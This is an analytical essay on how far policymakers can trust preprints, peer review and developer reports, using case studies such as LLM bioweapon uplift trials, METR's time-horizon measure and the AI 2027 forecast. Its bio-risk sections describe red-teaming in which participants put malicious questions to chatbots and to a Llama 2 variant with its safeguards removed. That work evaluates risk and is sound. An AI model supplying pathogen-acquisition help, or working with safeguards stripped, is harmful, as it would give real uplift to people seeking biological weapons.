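If referees correct many errors, published papers should often differ from their preprints. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* describes this as an implication of the view that preprints are less reliable. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this prediction during COVID-19, because so many medical studies appeared first as preprints.

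*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* followed 152 preprints from 2021, of which journals later published 119. The preprint and published versions differed in their outcomes, analyses, results or conclusions in 65 of the 119 cases (55%), but the main conclusion changed in only two. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* also found mostly trivial differences in the estimated effects of drugs, although the direction changed in one trial.

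Studies from early in the pandemic were less stable. *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* examined 139 studies that had more than one version. The conclusion in the abstract changed in 24% of them, and 21% had an important change in results, meaning that the estimated effect moved by at least 10% or crossed the usual threshold of statistical significance. These figures include changes between preprint versions, before any journal version. In a third of the cases where results changed, the number of patients also changed, which suggests that the authors had added data and that the changes may have had nothing to do with referees.

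If a preprint and its published version differ little, the preprint may have been sound already, or the referees may have missed its errors. The *BMJ* trials give some reason to take the second explanation seriously. Authors may also prepare a preprint more carefully because they expect referees to read it. Comparing the two versions would not detect that benefit of peer review.

Selection is a further problem, because researchers can only compare a preprint with its published version if a journal has published one. In the sample of 152 trials, 33 preprints had no published version, and these are the ones that referees are most likely to have rejected. The share of all 152 preprints with a wrong or changed conclusion could be anywhere from 1% (2 of 152), if the conclusions of all 33 were right, to 23% (35 of 152), if they were all wrong. The 2% figure covers only published pairs, so it can't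 show where in that range the true share lies.

The gap is bigger for AI policy, where more than half of the preprints that Tran and colleagues traced had not appeared in a refereed venue. AI governance papers also vary more than drug trials, which normally follow a protocol that fixes the main outcome in advance. The COVID-19 results therefore justify using a good preprint of a clinical trial before a journal accepts it, but are much weaker support for trusting an unrefereed forecast or survey of AI companies.

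### Refereed results that failed

Referees repeatedly miss some errors. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, describe one in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023). Researchers are supposed to test a predictive model on data not used to train it. "Leakage" occurs when information from the test data gets into the training, making the model appear more accurate than it is. Kapoor and Narayanan collected earlier critiques from 17 scientific fields, which together had identified leakage in 294 papers.

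Kapoor and Narayanan then re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several articles in political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models were far better at this than logistic regression, a standard, decades-old statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, which gave the model clues about the cases it would be tested on. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression.

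The 294 papers can't be used to estimate an error rate, because Kapoor and Narayanan gathered known failures rather than a random sample. The papers do show a kind of mistake that is hard to catch by reading, since it is often in the code or in the order in which the researchers processed their data. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on mistakes in published numbers, gives a simpler example from epidemiology, in which a paper misreports a relative risk of 1.07 as 1.70. Referees are unlikely to notice, and another researcher could then use the wrong number in a policy analysis.

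A recent case from climate economics shows what can happen when officials rely on a refereed result. In April 2024 *Nature* published "The economic commitment of climate change" by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. The headline figure was a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. Retraction Watch's *Authors retract Nature paper projecting high costs of climate change* (2025) noted that readers had accessed the paper more than 300,000 times and that other publications had cited it 168 times. The US Congressional Budget Office mentioned it in a report in December 2024, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, cited it too. (The source for both is Legal Insurrection (2025), a conservative blog that is hostile to climate policy.)

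In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study by Kotz and his colleagues. The news agency Fergana reported that one, by researchers at Stanford, found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had greatly inflated the estimated global losses. Kotz and his colleagues told Retraction Watch that they broadly agreed with the criticisms. They corrected the data, changed their method and publicly posted a revised analysis that month. *Nature* judged the changes too extensive for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December, planning to submit a new version, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025).

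The revision widened the estimated range of damage by mid-century from 11–29% to 6–31%. The probability that damages would differ between high and low emissions by 2050 fell from 99% to 90%. Climate change would still be costly on these figures, but the original paper overstated the certainty of its results. *Nature*'s referees had approved it, and the critiques appeared about 16 months later, after the paper had entered official reports. Unrefereed studies have misled policymakers too, so a single retraction is not a reason to prefer them. But an official who cites a refereed paper should check for later critiques and corrections, particularly if the result is new and much larger than earlier estimates.

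### How much acceptance should change a reader's mind

The strength of the label "peer reviewed" can be expressed as a likelihood ratio: how much more probable acceptance is if a paper is sound than if it is unsound. The rule for using it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a journal receives 100 sound and 100 unsound papers and accepts 40% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. Acceptance then doubles the odds that a paper is sound (a likelihood ratio of 2). The journal publishes 60 papers, 40 of them sound, so an accepted paper is 67% likely to be sound, compared with 50% for a submitted one. It rejects 60 sound and 80 unsound papers, so a rejected paper is 43% likely to be sound. Rejection is weaker evidence than acceptance here because the journal rejects most papers of both kinds.

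Other acceptance rates, also invented, give very different results from the same even odds:

| Imaginary venue | Sound papers accepted | Unsound papers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance | Chance of soundness if accepted | Chance of soundness if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The journal above | 40% | 20% | 2 | 67% | 43% |
| Also checks data and code | 40% | 5% | 8 | 89% | 39% |
| Very selective, mainly on importance | 8% | 4% | 2 | 67% | 49% |
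| Judges soundness alone | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% | 13% |
| Accepts nearly everything | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

Selectivity alone doesn't make a venue's decisions better evidence of soundness. The venue that accepts 8% of sound papers and 4% of unsound ones looks far more demanding than the first journal, but its acceptance is exactly as strong as evidence, and its rejection is almost no evidence at all. The strength of the evidence depends on how much better sound papers do than unsound ones. A venue that accepts most papers can be a better guide to soundness if its referees look for errors and ignore importance.

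The probability that an accepted paper is sound also depends on how likely its claim was to be sound before review. If sound papers are accepted at twice the rate of unsound ones (a likelihood ratio of 2), acceptance raises an 80% probability to 89% and a 20% probability to 33%. A surprising result in a refereed journal can therefore still be more likely wrong than right.

Authors can also submit rejected papers elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence found that other venues had published at least 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014. If authors in the example submit each paper to up to three similar journals that decide independently, 78% of the sound papers and 49% of the unsound ones will eventually be accepted. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, and an accepted paper is 62% likely to be sound. A paper that all three journals have rejected is only 30% likely to be sound, but readers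 rarely learn about rejections.

Many white papers and company reports were never submitted to a journal. If an institute publishes all its research on its own website, its sound and unsound reports are equally likely to lack peer review. The likelihood ratio is 1, so a reader who starts at 50% should stay there. But if authors avoided review because they expected referees to find problems, the lack of review would be evidence against a paper. If they withheld 20% of their sound papers and 40% of their unsound ones, a withheld paper would be 33% likely to be sound, given the same 50% starting point. A reader therefore needs to know something about the author's usual practice to judge what a lack of review implies. A five-year-old preprint with no journal version is more suspicious, if it comes from academics who normally publish in journals, than a think-tank report of the same age.

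The ratio of 2 is only an illustration. The NeurIPS experiments can't establish the real ratio, and neither can the *BMJ* trials, which had no sound papers for comparison. The real ratio must also differ between venues and types of claim.

Whether a paper has been peer reviewed matters less to someone who can assess it directly. An economist who has rerun the analysis and found it correct learns little more from hearing that two referees approved the paper. For a legislator's adviser with no training in economics, peer review may be one of the few clues available. Whether peer review is worthwhile depends partly on how much weight to give readers like this adviser.

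### Would research be better off without referees?

The philosophers Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright argue in *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021) that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Researchers would post work when they considered it ready, and others would then criticise it, build on it or ignore it. Journals could still select and comment on papers that were already public. Heesen and Bright conclude that the effects on knowledge would be positive or neutral wherever current evidence allows a reasonably confident prediction.

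Critics of peer review argue in part that its time and expense are well established and its benefits are not. In *Peer review*, written after he had left the *BMJ*, Smith (2006) reports that many journals took more than a year to review and publish a paper, and that a paper that completed the *BMJ*'s process cost about £1,000. He also describes a small study by his predecessor, Stephen Lock, who decided alone which of a series of submissions he would publish. Lock's choices differed little from those made through the full process. Smith cautions that Lock had designed the process and appointed the people who ran it, so they may have shared his taste.

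Peer review may be beneficial even though the evidence for a benefit is weak. Researchers have mostly compared one form of peer review with another. In 1997 Smith noted that nobody had compared peer review with a system in which editors published what they wanted and readers' letters exposed the weaknesses. The planted-error trials suggest some benefit, since finding three of nine major errors is better than finding none, provided the authors then correct them.

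The most important objection for policy is that readers outside the field rely on peer review more than specialists do. Specialists can judge a new paper themselves or ask a colleague, but a journalist or a minister's adviser often can't. Smith reported that readers seemed to fear an unfiltered internet and to want somebody to select research for them, and that even Ron LaPorte, an epidemiologist who had predicted the death of medical journals, saw a future for peer review. Heesen and Bright acknowledge that the assurance peer review gives outsiders is a difficulty for their proposal. In the invented example, if review were abolished, an outsider would have to give every paper a 50% chance of being sound, instead of 67% for some and 43% for others.

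An unreliable assurance can also do harm. Smith recalls a *Financial Times* news editor who was considering a *BMJ* article for the front page and asked only whether it had been peer reviewed. A reader who treats acceptance as proof, when it justifies only a move from 50% to 67% confidence, might be better off with no label and more caution. But this is as much a reason to explain the label as to abolish it, because without it people would still look for a shortcut, most obviously the author's reputation. In an experiment that Smith describes, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 published articles from prestigious institutions, gave them invented authors and affiliations, and resubmitted them to the journals that had printed them. Three journals recognised the article, and eight of the other nine rejected it, citing poor quality. Peters and Ceci saw this as bias against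 unknown institutions, although inconsistency alone could explain some of the rejections. If prestige influences referees that much, it might have even more influence on readers who have no other information about a paper's quality.

The two sides also disagree about who would criticise papers after publication. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Marcus Arvan, Bright and Heesen argue that open discussion would sort papers better than journals do, because it would attract more reviewers and the average of many judgements is usually more accurate than the average of a few. Their argument requires that reviewers take part, judge better than chance and be reasonably independent of one another. When the *Medical Journal of Australia* put accepted papers online with the referees' comments and invited responses, people liked the process but few papers changed. The *Nature* climate paper supports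 both positions. Outside critics found what the referees had missed, but the paper was one of the most prominent of the year, and the Congressional Budget Office had already used it. A report on AI licensing with 50 readers may never get a competent critic unless an editor asks for one.

Peer review could be reformed without being abolished. Smith suggested a quick, light review followed by open criticism. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention that NeurIPS could judge technical correctness and leave importance to readers, as the journal *PLOS One* does. The NeurIPS change would suit policymakers, who mostly need to know whether a result is right and can decide for themselves whether it matters.

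## What happened when unrefereed studies entered the AI policy debate?

Referees would probably have caught the main fault in the first studies of chatbots and biological weapons, because it was visible in the description of the method. They would have been less likely to spot unreliable data in a much-praised preprint on AI and scientific discovery, or a mismatch between the text and the code of a famous forecast. In a fourth case, refereed criticism of some popular methods already existed, but governments and organisations writing guidance on AI overlooked it.

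### Two preprints about AI and pandemics

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, June 2023) described an exercise on a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named candidate pathogens and described ways of obtaining them. The abstract concludes that language models will make such pathogens widely accessible once scientists have credibly identified them, even to people with almost no laboratory training.

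The evidence came from three groups of three or four people, each sharing one computer for the chatbots. Because no group worked without a chatbot and participants could also use search engines on their own devices, the exercise could not separate the chatbots' contribution from the web's. In their methods section, Soice and colleagues acknowledge that this was a qualitative classroom exercise without detailed records or pre-registration (publicly recording the plan of a study in advance). They also acknowledge that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process.

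In October, a second preprint, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), studied Llama 2, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) Meta had released for anyone to download and modify. At a hackathon, participants put openly malicious questions to the ordinary version and to one altered to remove its safeguards. They obtained some but not all of the information on the researchers' checklist. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

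An uplift study measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. Neither preprint had a group that used only the internet, so neither could measure uplift, and their results are consistent with a large uplift or none. For example, a chatbot whose users find six of ten pieces of information has added a lot if people with only a search engine find one, but nothing if those people also find six.

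### How policy papers used them

The most detailed early criticism was *Propaganda or Science*, a post by a pseudonymous critic that appeared on the forum LessWrong by early November 2023. The critic checked every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The paper argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly. The critic looked for evidence that a language model could supply information people could not easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of information was a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon.

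The citations provided little evidence of either. Some were background material, and others were statements by OpenAI and Anthropic. The most relevant statement, from Anthropic, gave conclusions without the underlying data. Only two were research papers on whether language models increase the risk. One was an essay without an experiment, and it did not settle whether chatbots taught dangerous topics any better than search engines. The other was the classroom exercise, which GovAI's paper cited twice.

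The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also cited the exercise to support a claim that chatbots could give step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. According to Soice and colleagues, the chatbots had pointed students to existing protocols, but the students had no time to ask for a walk-through. The essay and a statement from a biosecurity meeting cited the same preprint. A legislator's adviser who read all of these might have thought that several sources agreed, although much of the evidence came from a single one-hour classroom exercise.

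It is harder to show that governments relied on the preprints. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* describes the political mood of autumn 2023. Vice President Kamala Harris warned of AI-made bioweapons two days after the White House issued an executive order covering the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had raised the risk with Congress in July. Officials could have formed their view from such testimony, private briefings or the preprints.

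The critic's case had weaknesses too. Readers objected that GovAI's paper did not call for a ban on existing open models and expressly declined, in a footnote, to say they were already too risky. Some argued that a model good enough to speed up medical research would probably help with weapons as well. That argument is reasonable for future models, but neither preprint tested it.

One of Gopal's co-authors conceded much of the criticism. The team had discussed a search-engine control group before the hackathon and decided against it. The co-author agreed that, without one, the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by the conclusion about future models. The team posted a revised version of the paper on 1 November, within days of the first. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the revision stated that extra training on virology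 papers had made essentially no difference to the altered model, but reported no experiment to support this.

A competent referee would almost certainly have asked for the missing control group, since noticing its absence didn't require the raw data. A journal would probably have required a new experiment or a much more modest abstract. Review might have improved the policy papers less, because Soice and her colleagues had already stated the main limitations in their methods section, and the people citing their work left them out.

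### Adding the internet-only group

The first controlled study appeared in January 2024, seven months after the classroom exercise. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a report from the think tank RAND, organised 12 teams of three people who played the part of attackers. There were four scenarios. In each, one team had only the internet, and two teams had the internet and one of two language models. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours' work per person, to write a plan. Four biology experts and four security experts then scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The overall measure was the geometric mean of the two scores:

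viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 9 on one part and 1 on the other gets 3, where an ordinary average would give 5. The formula penalizes the low score because an attack needs both parts to work. Teams with one model scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Mouton and colleagues concluded that helping to plan such an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but they had not measured how far beyond.

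With only four teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Differences between people mattered more than the models did. RAND added three teams with other backgrounds. One had a lot of experience with language models but none in biology or military-style operations. Walsh (2024) noted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that this team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding ordinary teams. He also thought that RAND's press release went too far in saying that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, since the study had tested only planning.

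OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) came out the same month, with more participants and shorter tasks. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course answered questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Graders scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which group they came from. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and the average completeness score by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive.

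That conclusion depended partly on a statistical choice. Researchers who test many outcomes are more likely to find one that looks significant by luck, so they often set a stricter threshold. OpenAI did this, and Walsh reports that the results would have been significant otherwise. A stricter threshold is normal when the danger is a false claim of success, but in a safety study, false reassurance may be worse than a false alarm. A statistical referee would probably have asked OpenAI to report both results and justify the threshold. OpenAI warned against relying solely on statistical significance and said that its sample could detect only very large effects.

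The two studies supplied the comparison the preprints lacked, but they tested plans and information, not laboratory work. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, still concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concerns about AI and biological weapons, though this does not mean that the risk was small.

### A trial in a real laboratory

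Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much more demanding test, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on five practical tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet, with language models blocked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

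The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Hardly anyone did:

| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The result in the last row is too uncertain to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Because there were so few successes, Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

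Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference, but leaving out those who dropped out weakens randomisation's protection against bias. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. An analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the registered outcome.

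The trial is itself a preprint, and referees would have questions about it. The researchers lowered the success threshold for one core task after the laboratory work had ended, but before they learned which participants were in which group, which makes deliberate bias unlikely. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board. These representatives were consulted about aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers disclose all of this in the paper, along with the power calculation, which makes the trial easier to assess than the 2023 preprints, even though no referee had approved it when it appeared.

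The trial provides limited evidence about later models. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues caution against using the results to estimate the worst case, because both models and people's skill in using them are improving. Participants had four hours of training, and 40% of those with language models never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. People with more practice, or software that combines a model with specialised biology tools, might do much better.

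Computer-based tests suggest larger effects than the laboratory trial. In a 2026 study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology questions and exercises as novices without them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, reports that biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with the model and 0.37 with only the internet when planning for a catastrophic scenario, though assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Neither test involved laboratory work, and apparently nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, or of experienced biologists using any model. The laboratory trial took place two years after the classroom exercise, and its results came out six months later. By then, developers had released several newer models.

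GovAI's report on the same subject, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), states that GovAI's reports, including this one, go through double-blind peer review, in which authors and referees do not know one another's identities. Righetti is also one of two senior authors on the laboratory trial.

### The MIT preprint on scientific discovery

Readers can easily spot a missing control group, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the data in a well-designed study are genuine. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. He reported that a large American company had introduced an AI tool for finding new materials to 1,018 of its scientists at randomly chosen times. By his account, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and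 filed 39% more patents, and the number of new product prototypes rose by 17%. He also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

If true, this would have been important for policy, because economists disagree about how much AI will speed up growth, and a large part of the answer depends on whether it speeds up research. The paper described what appeared to be a randomised rollout in a real company, with effects on discoveries, patents and products. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it in the *Wall Street Journal*, and it attracted wide attention before any journal had accepted it.

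In January 2025, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor about the tool and the company. They could not resolve the doubts and took them to MIT, which carried out a confidential review. On 16 May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv and from the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. Acemoglu and Autor said they were speaking publicly because the paper was already affecting discussion of AI and science. MIT cited student privacy and did not publish its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what was wrong.

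Critics have since pointed to warning signs in the text. Ben Shindel, a blogger trained in materials science, doubted that a company would have given a junior student such detailed confidential data. He also questioned whether a novelty measure based on crystal structure could work for the range of materials in the paper. A specialist could have raised these points on first reading, although they do not establish where the data came from.

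Whether a referee would have done so depends on who the editor chose. An economics journal would have picked economists, who would have focused on the random rollout and the statistics, both of which looked strong. A materials scientist would have been more likely to notice that the setting was odd. Rerunning the code might not have exposed invented data. The surest check would have been to contact the company, but confidentiality agreements often prevent authors from naming the firms they study.

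The paper had already been submitted to a journal when MIT disavowed it, but nobody has published the referees' reports, if there were any, so we can't know whether peer review would have failed. The disavowal came six months after the preprint, whereas *Nature* took 16 months to publish critiques of its climate study. But it began with questions from one knowledgeable reader. Until then, the reputations of MIT and two famous economists had given many readers a reason to trust the paper, though neither economist had seen the data being collected.

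### METR's time horizon

A measurement that anyone can recalculate is less vulnerable to this problem, though it can still contain mistakes. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced its "time horizon" in a preprint of March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed or estimated how long skilled people needed for each. They then had AI models attempt the tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

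probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. If *h* is one hour and *b* is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a one-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work unattended for an hour. METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

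METR's time horizon measure attracted forecasters because it turned scattered test results into one line they could extend. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, METR estimated the horizon at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In March METR published an analysis of its modelling assumptions and a correction that cut the values for recent models by up to 20%.

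If the horizon doubles every 89 days, a 20% cut delays a forecast by only 29 days. The correction can have a more important effect on the estimated trend when it falls mainly on recent models. Anthropic released the two models in the example nine months apart, and the January figures imply a doubling every 113 days between them. If the later model's figure fell by the full 20% and the earlier one did not change, the doubling time would be 130 days. That is still much shorter than seven months, so the correction did not overturn METR's main finding that progress had sped up.

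Referees probably would not have found the fault, since they rarely rerun an analysis. They could more easily have questioned what the measure covers. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much real work, and few are very long. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and some models have reached that level. Forecasters who extend the trend line further are relying on an assumption that METR's data cannot yet test.

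### AI 2027 and its critics

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview in May that he had read it. One of its technical supplements forecast when AI would match the best human programmers at much greater speed and lower cost. One of the two methods used for that forecast extended the trend in METR's time horizon.

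In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of these models. His main target was the possibility, which the forecasters considered quite likely, that each doubling of the horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, the total time for all later doublings as well is

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = 10*T*

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 10*T* months, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, this happens in under four years. A model that needs ten doublings to reach the target would get there in about 29 months. A model a thousand times less capable would need 20 doublings and get there in about 40 months, only 10 or 11 months later. With a constant doubling time, it would get there 45 months later. Such a forecast depends heavily on the assumed acceleration and surprisingly little on how capable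 today's models are.

titotal argued that neither theory nor past data gave good support for this curve. He also found that part of the simulation left out a step described in the text, and that a graph used to promote the forecast did not show the curve in the model. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, replied in detail. He accepted some of the errors and revised the supplement, but defended the use of an accelerating trend as a matter of judgement. In December 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of coding some years later than the old one had.

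The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as evidence that the forecasters should have submitted their work to a journal. An editor could have refused to publish until they dealt with the objections. Without an editor, the forecasters could choose which of titotal's points to act on, and most people who read the scenario probably never saw his critique. A mathematically trained referee would very likely have noticed that the curve reached infinity, but would have been less likely to find the missing step in the simulation, because that required comparing the text with the code.

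However, the critique appeared 11 weeks after the scenario, whereas a paper submitted to *Nature* in April 2025 would, at the journal's median speed, have been accepted in February 2026, almost a third of the way through the period the scenario covers. The forecasters said that more than 100 people had given feedback before publication, but nobody had both the duty to check the model and the power to delay its release.

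Forecasts can also be checked against later events, which referees cannot do at the time of review. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The project was grading its own work, but the predictions were public and anyone could repeat the exercise. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that METR's horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, close to what the original forecast had assumed. Neither result settles the dispute about the curve, because a poorly justified model can give a roughly accurate forecast for a year or two, and the accelerating and constant trends differ most in the years still to come.

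### The methods in AI governance tools

Policymakers can also go wrong by missing research that has already passed review. The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research organisation, examined 18 "AI governance tools", its term for the guidance, questionnaires, frameworks and software with which governments and other bodies put AI principles into practice. In Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, Kate Kaye, a co-author of the resulting report, *Risky Analysis*, explains its finding that 38% of the tools included faulty methods of measuring fairness or explaining an AI system's decisions. (The nearest whole number is seven tools, or 38.9%.)

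One of the methods comes from American employment law. Under the four-fifths rule, a hiring process shows signs of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. A company that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants has a ratio of 60% and fails the test. Kaye says that experts dispute the rule's reliability even for hiring, and that it was not designed for AI. Software developers nevertheless built it into automated fairness tests, and governments adopted some of these. Singapore's testing software, for example, included a method connected with IBM that draws on the rule. A lending or medical system could pass such a test and still treat people unfairly, for instance by making many more mistakes about one group.

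The other two methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate which information most influenced a model's decision. If a bank's system rejects a loan, they might show that income counted for more than age. Both are very widely used, but Kaye cites a large scholarly literature that questions how well they work for complex models. For the refereed paper *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a deliberately biased model that both methods made look harmless, so an official who relied on either one could have approved it.

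LIME and SHAP had both passed peer review, first appearing at refereed conferences in 2016 and 2017. The referees approved them as contributions to computer science, not as ways for a regulator to decide whether a company had complied with the law. An official who checked only that each method came from a peer-reviewed paper would have accepted both. Later refereed papers showed their limits, and an official who searched for criticism would have found it. A referee who knew the field would probably have recommended caution, but governments do not normally send guidance to referees.

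According to Kaye, the 38% covers tools that mentioned SHAP or LIME, as well as those that suggested using them or an automated version of the four-fifths rule. A document that lists SHAP among several options, with a warning, is much less misleading than one that treats it as proof of compliance. "Faulty" is the World Privacy Forum's own judgement, and many specialists know the weaknesses of SHAP and LIME but still use them for limited purposes. The sample of 18 tools is also too small to give a reliable rate for government guidance in general.

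The review ran from April to October 2023, and new tools were still appearing as the researchers finished. Kaye thought most of the work she had seen was thoughtful, but that policymakers too often took their measurements from the companies whose products they were assessing. She preferred the approach in Chile, where the bidding rules for public contracts encourage agencies to tell vendors how to measure fairness and explainability. This lets officials choose the method, but they still need someone who knows the research well enough to choose a good one.

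## How much weight can a report bear when its author has a stake in the result?

A report by an author with a stake in the result is good evidence when the author admits something damaging or when outsiders can check the figures, but weak evidence for a convenient conclusion that depends on data nobody else can see. In drug research, industry sponsorship makes a favourable result about a quarter more likely. Nobody appears to have a comparable figure for AI, where developers hold much of the evidence and often write the reports themselves. In 2026 outside researchers examined two leading companies from the inside, but each company kept the right to remove non-public information from what the researchers published.

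### What only the developer can know

Kaye objects to officials taking measurements from the companies they are assessing, but often nobody else can supply them. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reported that companies had produced over 90% of notable AI models in 2025. For several of the most resource-intensive models, developers no longer disclose the training code, dataset size or training time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. That is true, but it means trusting Anthropic on a question in which it has a large financial interest.

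System cards mix claims of very different strength. Anyone with access to a released model can rerun its public benchmarks, but only the developer and testers it admits can repeat a test on a version without safeguards. The developer also chooses which dangers to test for and how hard to test for them, so a low score for a dangerous skill may mean that the model lacks it or that the testers gave up too early. A high score is less ambiguous. In Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the finding that biologists planned better with the model than with the internet alone is fairly credible, since a company selling the model would usually prefer to report a smaller gap. The more reassuring finding, that none of the plans was fully workable, depends more on how Anthropic designed the test.

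An outside reader with access can find weaknesses that the public would miss. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, a broader assessment of the dangers its models pose. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk because of its framing, small sample and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. Anthropic then planned changes to the report, but METR repeated both criticisms in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A journal's referees might have raised the same points, but readers would probably never have seen them.

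### How much sponsorship changes results in medicine

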